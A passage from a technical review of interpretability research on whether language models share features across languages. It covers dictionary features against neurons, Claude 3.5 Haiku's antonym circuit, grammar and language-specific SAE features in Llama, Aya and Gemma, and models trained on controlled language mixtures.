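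Within this range, steering a feature often affected more than its label suggested. Increasing a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6 per cent, while a feature for immigration changed them by 3.9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a feature does not reliably predict what steering it will do. So a feature that activates for a concept in six languages might have different side effects in each.

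### Features against neurons

A feature in the residual stream could be a copy of a neuron in an earlier layer. To check, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of the features in the 1M dictionary and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations and those of every neuron in earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and their neurons.

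The critic thought 0.3 was remarkably high. If a feature and a neuron were unrelated, their correlation over 100,000 tokens would typically be around 0.003. The highest correlation among 240,000 such neurons, the critic's guess at the number in the earlier layers, would be only about 0.016, and correlations in the critic's simulation of random activity stayed below 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 therefore shows that features and neurons are related, which is unsurprising because the features summarise a stream to which the neurons contribute. But the team wanted to know whether a neuron could replace the feature. At a correlation of 0.3, the neuron accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in the feature's activations, far too little for that. The team gave no breakdown of the other 18 per cent of features, some of which might closely match a neuron. Other researchers have since found dictionary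 features in open models that closely match individual neurons.

A low correlation does not show that the neuron is polysemantic, either. For example, a feature might be equally active on a concept in twelve languages, while a neuron is active on that concept in only one of them. If both are rare and either on or off, their correlation is the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29. This neuron would count among the 82 per cent even though it is monosemantic and merely specific to one language. The team's visual inspection counts against this explanation for most of the pairs they looked at, because such a neuron would resemble the feature in meaning.

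The team also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. They then repeated the automated test from the one-layer study on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, this time with Claude 3 Opus, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Random features also scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0-to-3 scale used for the bridge feature. The team graphed both results but did not state the averages.

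These tests compare features and neurons more fairly than the showcase examples do, because the team drew both at random. Neurons might do better with an activation cut-off, as Ameisen and colleagues found. Automated scoring also has known faults, such as giving high scores to features from a randomly initialised network. But inspection by hand and the blind ratings in the one-layer study led to the same conclusion.

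The paper's comparisons with neurons don't cover translation or images, and neither its body nor its appendices report a test of neurons on the six Wikipedia sentences or the photographs. The claim that features are shared across languages and modalities while neurons are not therefore combines two findings, that some selected features are shared and that random neurons are usually hard to interpret. The bridge feature belongs to the 34M dictionary, but the correlations with neurons come from the 1M dictionary, so the team did not report whether any neuron responds to the bridge.

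The team also selected the feature and the neurons differently. They found the bridge feature by looking for interesting features among about 12 million alive ones, but they picked the neurons at random. A random feature might do badly on translated sentences, and the best neuron might do well. The team could have tested this with few new methods. They could have ranked every neuron by its average activation on each of the six sentences, scaled to the neuron's usual level, and checked whether the same neuron came near the top each time. They could then have rated that neuron's specificity as they did for the bridge feature, and repeated the test with the photographs.

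## Claude 3.5 Haiku: one circuit for "the opposite of small" in three languages

The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that some features are active in several languages, but the team steered the model in only one language at a time, so they did not test whether features found in one language do the same job in another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, traced how it reached the answer, and replaced parts of the computation with features taken from other prompts.

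### Reading an attribution graph

The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features spread over all of Haiku's layers. It imitates the MLPs imperfectly, so the team built a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they added an error term for the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original run. On that prompt, the copy produces exactly Haiku's output. This match doesn't show how good the features are because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses.

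With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later one is linear, and researchers can draw these effects as a graph. The nodes are the active features at each token position, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The value of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, and the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes "large" receives 1.8 from a smallness feature, 0.1 from a feature for French text and 0.6 from an error term. Its total input is 2.5, and 24 per cent of that is unexplained because error terms have no incoming edges.

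Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they test by intervening on the real model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases, which include the antonym circuit, are successes.

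### The antonym circuit

All three prompts end with an opening quotation mark, so the next word has to be the answer. On the word for "small", features in the early layers represent its meaning as a size. At the final token, a group of features in the middle layers is active just before the model predicts an opposite. These antonym features activate a third group, which promotes words for "large" in several languages. The French word for "opposite", *contraire*, is split into more than one token, and the model has to combine them before it activates the multilingual features.

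Other features represent the language of the text. Some are active on an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and others at the beginning of a Chinese document. These language features activate output features that select the word for "large" in the right language. The one-layer model had no later layers where this selection could happen.

The multilingual groups contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The team had already identified these groups as multilingual, so 20 out of 27 is not the proportion of the whole circuit that is shared across the three languages. However, some of the other seven features may be narrower versions of one concept, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they can detect a lower bound.

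### Replacing one part at a time

The team treated the computation as an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language, and replaced each separately. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

| Part replaced | Features suppressed | Features put in their place | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features, middle layers, final token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
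| Operand | Smallness features, early layers, on the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Language features, first few layers, final token | Language features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first replacement is the best evidence that the model uses the same features across languages. Synonym features found on an English prompt changed the answer to a Chinese prompt, and the new answer was in Chinese, whereas the activation of the antonym features on a Chinese prompt shows only that they are present. The features that promote "large" also became less active, as the graph predicted. Features earlier in the circuit did not change, but this is not evidence for the graph, because a change in a middle layer cannot affect earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues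 regard effects on the model's output as the most important check.

The operand replacement supports the same conclusion about the word's meaning. Many features seemed to be active simply on the words "hot" and "small", and the team chose the ones with the most influence in the graph. The result shows that these features are enough to change the answer in all three languages, though features for the particular words may also contribute.

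Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer, but the model still gave the opposite of "small". If those features also carried part of the meaning, replacing them should have disturbed the answer itself. The choice of language is therefore at least partly separate from the choice of meaning.

To replace the operation, the team had to set the synonym features to an unnatural strength, six times their activation on the English synonym prompt. This may be partly because the transcoder captures only some of the model's antonym signal, and the injected features have to outweigh the rest. A push this strong could produce an effect that never occurs in the model's ordinary computation, but an arbitrary push would be unlikely to produce a correct synonym in the right language each time. The new answer also overtook the old one at a similar strength in all three languages, about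 four times the original activation. If the features suited English better than Chinese, the Chinese prompt should have needed a stronger push.

Each replacement also combines suppression with injection, so none of them shows how much Haiku normally relies on the suppressed features. The synonym and antonym features are also not simply opposites. Every synonym feature's encoder vector had a positive inner product with every antonym feature's, and the lowest inner product between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative, so subtracting the antonym features would add little of the synonym direction.

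### The missing step and the default language

The graph does not show how "small" becomes "large". The antonym features seem to act by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on. The method keeps attention patterns fixed, so an edge can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Lindsey and colleagues draw this link as a dotted line and describe it as a concrete example of a weakness in their method. The operation replacement is evidence that the link exists, but how the link works remains unknown.

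English also has a special place in the circuit. The multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, and answers in those languages depend more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English. They work mainly by suppressing features that would make the English word less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. One of the suppressed features promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French.

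This bears on a dispute about whether multilingual models "think in English". Lindsey and colleagues cite studies that found English-centred representations and others that found shared ones. They think Haiku's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, with English as the default output. The interventions support the claim about multilingual features, since a model that needed a separate circuit for each language would not have responded in the same way to features from an English prompt. But the shared features are not necessarily connected equally to every language.

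### The same question in neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the antonym study on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by measuring the MLP's output after it returns to the residual stream, where individual axes have no special role. When they measured neurons inside the MLP and used a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly on a subject–verb agreement test, and neuron circuits did not need to be larger than SAE feature circuits.

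The antonym task used six adjectives (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. The experiment measured how well each neuron separated the prompts for one language, adjective or quality (size, speed or temperature) from the rest. Hundreds of neurons separated languages well, and tens separated adjectives or qualities. Language neurons were most common in the last layers, while the neurons for qualities were only in the middle layers.

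One neuron in layer 16, whose description is about the word "hot", had an area under the ROC curve of 1, meaning that every prompt about "hot", in any of the nine languages, ranked above all 45 others. So a single neuron can be shared across languages, at least within this test. The researchers found no single neuron for the antonym relation and none that controlled the output language, but Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on groups of features in Haiku.

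The neurons might still be polysemantic in ordinary text. The test is good at finding neurons that matter for this task, but it shows little about what else they do, because 54 similar prompts contain few of the unrelated things a neuron might respond to. Another neuron also separated the "hot" prompts perfectly and contributed about three times as much to their answers, but its description concerns the word "is".

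### Counting shared features in translated paragraphs

To find out how common sharing is beyond one question, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one:

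$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each version activates 1,000 features and they share 500, the overlap is 500 out of 1,500 distinct features, or one third. The baseline was the same calculation on unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which accounts for features that are active on almost any text.

Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers overlapped more across languages. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise found that changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

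An English paragraph and its French translation often contain the same names and numbers, so some of their overlap may come from spelling, which the baseline of unrelated paragraphs does not control for. The pairs that include Chinese are more informative because the two versions share less text.

In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported that the overlap also rose as passages became longer. The rise might have come from spurious activations, because the score counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. It might also have come from the model building up a fuller representation as it processed more of the text. To distinguish these explanations, they measured the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and between the last sentences. First and last sentences are about the same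 length on average. The last sentences usually overlapped more, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did.

Both results fit the second explanation, since a model that has understood more of a text should represent it more like its translation and less like a different text. They don't rule out an effect of length itself, because a longer passage gives each shared feature more chances to be active in both versions. Jermyn and Gurnee's report appeared among updates that the team asks readers to treat as preliminary.

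### Two models and two dictionaries

Lindsey and colleagues ran the same measurement on a smaller model, almost certainly the 18-layer research model mentioned in their acknowledgements. Haiku's features overlapped more, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

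The authors conclude that sharing increases with scale, but two models are little evidence of a trend, and each model had its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report the figures for the largest dictionary they trained on each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
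| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's dictionary has more active features per token than the smaller model's, which could produce more accidental matches. But the active fraction of each dictionary is similar, at about 8 features per million for Haiku and 9 for the smaller model. If all features were equally common, an active feature would be about equally likely to match by chance in either model.

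The reconstruction error is harder to dismiss. Haiku's transcoder misses nearly twice as large a share of what the MLPs compute as the other model's does. If the missing part is mainly rare, language-specific detail, the remaining features will look more shared than the model is. Feature splitting could have the opposite effect, since a larger dictionary has more room for separate French and Chinese versions of one concept. The team trained transcoders of several sizes on both models, starting from 300,000 features. Repeating the overlap measurement at each size would show how much of Haiku's higher overlap depends on dictionary size.

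## Llama, Aya and Gemma: shared grammar features and single-language features

The Haiku experiments covered three languages in a model whose internals only Anthropic can study. Other researchers have trained or downloaded dictionaries for open models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and tested them on as many as 23 languages. Some report features shared by many languages, while others report features that respond to a single language. The two groups selected features by different criteria, and most features that meet one criterion don't meet the other.

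### Grammar features in Llama 3 and Aya

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in two models of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. More than 90 per cent of Llama's training text was English, whereas Cohere designed Aya to support 23 languages. The researchers took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have labelled the grammatical properties of every word, and kept the concepts labelled in at least six languages.

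For each concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a sentence contains, say, a plural. The probe's input was the residual stream after the middle layer, summed over the tokens of the sentence. They also trained an SAE with about 33,000 features on the same layer, and estimated how much each feature influenced the probe's output $m$:

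$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{ref}} - a)$$

$a$ is the feature's activation, $a_{\text{ref}}$ is its activation on a reference input without the concept, and the gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which the probe's output changes with $a$. In practice they used a more accurate version that evaluates the gradient at ten points between the two activations. They then kept the 32 most influential features for each concept and language.

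The overlap between languages, measured as it was for the translated paragraphs in Haiku, reached 50 per cent for some concepts, or about 21 shared features between two sets of 32. One gender feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. This is a little surprising because the same noun can have different genders in different languages ("bridge" is masculine in French and feminine in German), so a shared gender feature has to follow each language's grammar.

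Some of the overlap might come from features that help with any grammatical question. To check, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the multilingual features for different concepts and found an average overlap of 13.9 per cent, so the features are fairly specific to their concepts. But the features for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6 per cent, probably because many pronouns and adjectives express both at once, so a feature labelled "masculine" may partly be a feature for singular words.

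The SAE was trained mostly on English text, yet it responds to Turkish plurals. Like the photographs that activated Claude 3 Sonnet's text-trained features, this is good evidence that the model represents the two similarly. But the SAE was less likely to learn features that occur only in Turkish, so the overlap probably overstates how much of Turkish grammar the model shares with English. The SAE's reconstructions were also worse in some languages. When they replaced the real activations, the model kept 93 per cent of its predictive performance in English and French, 85 per cent in Turkish and 81 per cent in Chinese.

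### What removing and steering the grammar features did

Brinkmann and colleagues counted a feature as multilingual if it was among the top 32 for at least two languages. When they removed all the multilingual features for a concept in Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as close to chance. When they removed only the top quarter of these features, ranked by number of languages and size of effect, accuracy fell to 64 per cent. Removing a few very widely shared features therefore caused most of the drop.

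These experiments measured the probes, not the model's own output. A probe can depend on information that the model never uses when it writes, and the researchers noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the generated text.

Researchers tested the features' effect on output separately, by steering the model while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they chose one multilingual feature by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation at the last token position of each generation step. They then used a probe to check whether the translation had changed as intended, for example from present to past tense. Steering one feature was often enough, though it often failed for some concepts. Side effects were small, since probes for the other concepts usually gave the same result as before.

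The same feature changed the grammar of translations into several languages, which is evidence of shared use. This evidence is somewhat weaker than that from Haiku, where the synonym features began to dominate the output at about the same strength in English, French and Chinese. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some of their interventions produced broken text.

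Overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, which suggests that a model doesn't need a balanced mixture of languages in its training data to develop shared grammar features. But the two models differ in other ways, so a proper test requires models that differ only in their training mixture.

### Features that mark one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, started from the opposite question. They used ready-made SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, with 131,072 features for the MLP output of each of its 16 layers. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts a technique that Tang and colleagues had developed for neurons. For every feature $j$ in layer $i$, it measures how often the feature is active on text in language $k$:

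$$p_{i,j}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}(z_j^i > 0) \mid \text{text in language } k\right]$$

where $z_j^i$ is the feature's activation, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives a distribution $p'$ over the $l$ languages, whose entropy measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread:

$$\text{LAPE}_{i,j} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p_{i,j}^{\prime k} \ln p_{i,j}^{\prime k}$$

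Suppose a feature is active on 40 per cent of French tokens, 4 per cent of Spanish and Italian tokens, and 2 per cent of English tokens. The normalised values are 0.8, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.71. A feature equally active in all four languages would have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39.

To be selected, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples in at least one language. Andrylie and colleagues then assigned it to every language in which its activation probability was at least half of its maximum. The feature in the example would count as French-specific if it were active in nearly every French example, but as shared if it were also active on 25 per cent of Spanish tokens.

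Out of about two million features, 540 were specific to one of the 15 languages tested and 503 were shared by two or more. The language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This partly agrees with the results for translated paragraphs in Haiku, where overlap was low in the last layers but also in the first.

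GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of the 540 language-specific features. In an automated test of how well the descriptions predicted when the features were active, the median accuracy was about 75 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Some descriptions seem too narrow. Several Korean features are described as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but few sentences mention Sejong, and each of the 540 features was active in at least 98 per cent of the examples in some language. The descriptions are based on each feature's 40 strongest examples, so they probably cover only a small part of what the features respond to.

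A feature's strongest activations can also come from a language other than the one it is classed under, because SAE-LAPE considers how often a feature is active and ignores how strongly. One feature classed as Japanese was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words, and one classed as Turkish was also active on verb endings in Romance languages.

### Interventions in fifteen languages

To test whether the model uses these features, Andrylie and colleagues added or subtracted all the features for one language, at every token position and in every layer that had them, at 0.2 times each feature's maximum activation. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a higher value means worse predictions. Subtracting one language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language and had relatively little effect on the other 14. Adding them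 barely affected that language but could seriously disrupt others. English was an exception, possibly because its features are more finely divided and too rarely active to pass the thresholds.

When the model generated text without a prompt, adding a language's features made it more likely to write in that language. Some outputs were code whose comments and text strings changed language while the syntax stayed in English. Adding the features more strongly made more of the text incoherent.

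Subtracting the features shared by all 15 languages, at a strength of 0.4, raised perplexity in every language. The increases ranged from 10 per cent in English and French to about 25 per cent in Chinese and 26 per cent in Turkish and Bulgarian, though the researchers describe the effect as even. The model uses these features in all 15 languages but seems to depend on them more in some than in others.

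### Why the two studies don't conflict

In Brinkmann and colleagues' study, a feature had to help a probe distinguish sentences within one language. A feature active on all French text can't help tell French plurals from singulars, so it would be unlikely to reach the top 32 however important it was to the model. SAE-LAPE requires a feature to be active in nearly every example in some language, so a plural feature fails if too many sentences have no plurals, whether or not it is shared. The invented features below, all from one imaginary model, show how the two methods would sort features. The last two are active in every example.

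| Feature | French tokens | English tokens | Helps a probe for plurals? | SAE-LAPE result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals in any language | 6% | 6% | In both languages | Too rare to count |
| French plural articles | 4% | 0% | In French only | Too rare to count |
| French text | 40% | 1% | No | French-specific |
| Ends of clauses | 15% | 15% | No | Shared |

All four features could be active in the same French sentence, much as meaning features and language features were both active in Haiku's antonym circuit.

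The totals of 540 and 503 therefore don't measure how many of the model's concepts are shared. They count only very frequent features, which leaves out nearly all features for particular things, such as a bridge. Brinkmann and colleagues' 50 per cent applies to grammar, which they chose because many languages mark the same grammatical categories. Even within grammar, many influential features mattered in only a few languages.

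Brinkmann and colleagues used the residual stream at one middle layer, while Andrylie and colleagues used the MLP output of every layer and found most of the language-specific features in the middle layers or later. The two studies also used dictionaries of different sizes, which can affect feature splitting.

### Neurons on the same fifteen languages

Andrylie and colleagues also ran SAE-LAPE's predecessor on Llama's neurons, with the same texts, and ran the same tests on the neurons. Subtracting a language's neurons affected that language too, but the effect was smaller than with SAE features and spread more to other languages.

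The other test was language identification. For each text, the researchers counted how often features assigned to each language were active and chose the language with the highest total. On 15 languages, this method did slightly worse than fastText, a standard text classifier, while the same method using neurons did poorly. But when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2, features and neurons both performed about as well as fastText overall, with weaker results for some languages.

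The comparison was also harder on the neurons in three ways:

- The features had to be specific to one language. The neurons were the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy, which could include neurons shared by several languages.
- A neuron counted as active whenever its value was above zero. For Llama 2 70B, the 95th percentile of neurons' activation probabilities was about 0.5, compared with 0.0007 for the SAE features, so this cut-off lets in a great deal of weak neuron activity.
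- In Llama's MLP, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a second number, which can be negative. The steering formula leaves this number out, so "adding" a neuron may sometimes push the model the wrong way.

A higher cut-off and a stricter selection of neurons would make the result more convincing. Arora and colleagues found language neurons in a larger Llama model, which suggests that neurons specific to one language exist. Brinkmann and colleagues did not include neurons in their experiments. They cite Stanczak and colleagues, who found that probes for different languages often relied on the same individual units in smaller models. That work lacked strong evidence from interventions. Neither of the two dictionary studies tested whether Llama has individual neurons for plurals or past tense in many languages.

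### A toxicity classifier trained in English

A more practical test of sharing is to train a classifier on features from text in one language and use it on text in another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues did this for toxic text with Gemma 2 9B and the SAEs Google released for it (*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, 2025). They summed each feature's activations over a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these binary values.

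The table below gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 1. The last column gives the overlap between the 20 most important features of the English classifier and those of the classifier trained in the test language.

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
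| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

An overlap of 0.237 means that about eight of the 20 features are the same, and 0.061 means about two. The languages rank in the same order by overlap as by transfer, including in the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with the idea that shared features let the classifier work across languages, although four languages are too few to be sure. The English classifier still works well on Russian, even though most of the Russian classifier's top 20 features are unique to it. The classifiers use thousands of features, so one can work on another language without the top 20 matching. When several features carry similar information, small differences in the training data can also determine which ones rank highest.

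Language may not be the main obstacle to transfer. Spanish and German are closer to English than Russian is, but the English classifier did worse on them than on Russian. Translating the texts into English barely changed the scores (from 0.592 to 0.593 for Chinese), though translation should have helped if the features were failing on foreign words. The texts in each language may contain different kinds of toxicity, or the people who labelled them may have had different standards. Translation may also soften insults.

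Gallifant and colleagues also trained classifiers on the raw residual stream. Averaged over languages, the best score was 0.794 for SAE features and 0.792 for raw activations, even though the features came from every token of the text and the raw activations only from the last. This result is much less favourable to features than Anthropic's experiment on biological weapons. A classifier that works in a new language is therefore weak evidence for shared SAE features specifically, because raw activations may transfer just as well. The experiment did not include neurons.

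### When the model settles on a language

In the most recent of these studies, *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied at which layer Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B settle what to say and in which language. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the residual stream vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied in a vector from a different sentence or an average vector over many sentences, or added the average difference between the vectors of the successful and failing prompts.

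In Gemma, which has 34 layers, all four methods switched the output to English about equally well at layers 15 and 16, so the vector at that point contains a signal to write in English that doesn't depend on the particular sentence. From layer 17, the vector from the same sentence did better than the others. The same change appeared in a reading-comprehension task with four possible answers. Copying the vector from the same question in another language raised accuracy from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while copying it from a different question left accuracy close to chance. Most target languages other than English were settled only around layers 22 to 24. Llama and Aya went through the same stages in the same order, though the stages were less sharply separated in Llama.

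Qian and Scherrer then tested whether sparse features could explain the switch to English, using Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. They took the average difference between the successful and failing vectors and measured how much of it the directions of the 50 most relevant features could reproduce. These directions reproduced 80 per cent at layer 13, 48 per cent at layer 15, 54 per cent at layer 16 and 76 per cent at layer 17, so the features fit worst where the switch happens. All four figures are well above the 2 per cent or so that 50 random directions in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions would reproduce. But when they removed or added the three to seven features per layer that they had verified by hand, at most 5 per cent of outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention. Copying the whole vector produced English in 76 to 97 per cent of cases.

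For closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, 50 features reproduced more than 90 per cent of the difference between them at layers 24 and 25, but changing those features did not switch the output language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that features can represent a language sparsely without having a causal effect on the output. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because even copying the whole vector changed the language in only 6 or 7 per cent of cases. The output language probably depends on other token positions, in which case no feature at the last position could have changed it.

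These failures are compatible with the results of Andrylie and colleagues, who changed the output language by steering all of a language's features at every position and in many layers. Qian and Scherrer edited one position in one layer, and only at the first step of generation. A feature can reliably indicate French text, and help produce French when many such features act together, without determining the output language by itself.

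The dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately in Qwen and Llama than in Gemma, which limits the conclusions about those two models. At the last token of these prompts, the length of the reconstruction error was 4 to 10 per cent of the activation vector's length in Gemma, 27 to 55 per cent in Qwen and 45 to 74 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, the features again failed to switch the output to English, but the dictionary's poor reconstruction may explain the failure. In Llama, Qian and Scherrer found no feature exclusive to one language and did not attempt the test.

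## Models trained on controlled mixtures of five languages

Researchers who study Llama, Gemma or Haiku cannot control the mixture of languages the models were trained on. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models as well as the dictionaries. They varied the proportion of English and kept almost everything else the same to test whether features become shared across languages only when one language dominates the training text.

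### Nine small models

The models read English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and come in two kinds.

| | GPT-2-style | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Parameters | 178 million | 68.5 million |
| Training text | Web pages | Simple synthetic stories, translated into all five languages |
| Training tokens | 3.55 billion | 1.37 billion |
| Share of English | 20, 50, 70 or 90%, and one model with none | 20, 50, 70 or 90% |

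The other four languages split the remainder equally. In the GPT-2-style model with 90 per cent English, each gets 2.5 per cent, or about 89 million tokens, compared with 710 million in the balanced model.

Every mixture uses the same tokeniser. The team built its 119,547-token vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language. They also trained the transcoders on equal numbers of activations from each language, even for models trained mostly on English. This avoids the bias towards English in Brinkmann and colleagues' SAE. Each transcoder has 24,576 features per layer.

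The models trained on 90 per cent English text still predicted text in the other languages fairly well. Harrasse and colleagues infer that much of what these models learned transfers between languages. That is plausible, but they don't report the obvious control, a model trained only on the same 89 million tokens of Arabic.

### The entropy score

To measure how widely a feature is shared, the team cut text into sequences of 16 tokens and counted a feature as active on a sequence if it was active on at least one token. With $A_l(f)$ as the number of sequences in language $l$ on which feature $f$ is active, the score is

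$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f), \qquad p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}$$

This is the same entropy as in SAE-LAPE and its predecessor for neurons, *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), but it uses counts instead of probabilities. Counts are comparable across languages only if the sample contains the same amount of text in each language.

| Where the feature is active | Calculation | Score |
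|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the five languages | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 50% in each of two languages | −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 90% in one language, 2.5% in each of the others | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 4 × 0.025 ln 0.025 | 0.46 |
| One language only | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

The feature with 90 per cent of its activity in one language therefore gets 29 per cent of the maximum score.

The team averaged the scores over each layer, weighting each feature by how often it is active. Their main results use only the 100 sequences on which each feature is most strongly active, because counting every activation would make some features look shared when they mostly stand for a single token. Many features in the first layers are like this, and they are also weakly active on unrelated tokens when the dictionary is limited in size.

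### The rise and fall across layers

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The curve had much the same shape whether English made up 20 per cent of the training text or 90 per cent. The model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, also showed this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. The usual commercial models could not have provided this evidence, because they are all trained on a great deal of English.

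The team also looked for a bias towards English in the features themselves. They compared the directions of features that contributed to a correct answer with the vectors the model uses to score output words. The directions were about as close to the vector for the answer in the prompt's language as to the vector for its English equivalent. Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma defaults to English, but in the language of its output. Both results can hold if a model represents a concept without favouring English and then tends to express it in English.

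A form of correlation analysis, which needs no dictionary, also gives evidence of shared structure in the middle layers. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) used it to compare models' activations on different languages, and the similarity began to rise in the middle layers after only 5,000 training steps. Language-specific neurons became rarer at first, then more common for the rest of training, which suggests that a model can develop more shared structure and more language-specific units at the same time.

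The fall in the average score towards the output is harder to interpret because the average is weighted by how often each feature is active. Suppose a layer has 500 features that are equally active in all five languages, each on one token in a thousand. It also has five features that each mark one language, score 0.46, and are active on a tenth of all tokens. The plain average is 1.60, but the weighted average is 1.04 because those five features account for half of the activity. A few very active language features could therefore produce the drop even if the number of shared features stayed the same. The team found such features in the last layers.

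The low scores in the first layers depend partly on how the score is computed. Scores were higher when the team counted all activations instead of the top 100 sequences, and the gap was largest in the earliest layers. This may partly explain why *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, an SAE study of Gemma 2 2B in the same five languages, found instead that shared features dominate the early layers. Andrylie and colleagues also found their most widely shared features in the early and middle layers of Llama.

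### Four layers, and a ready-made Llama

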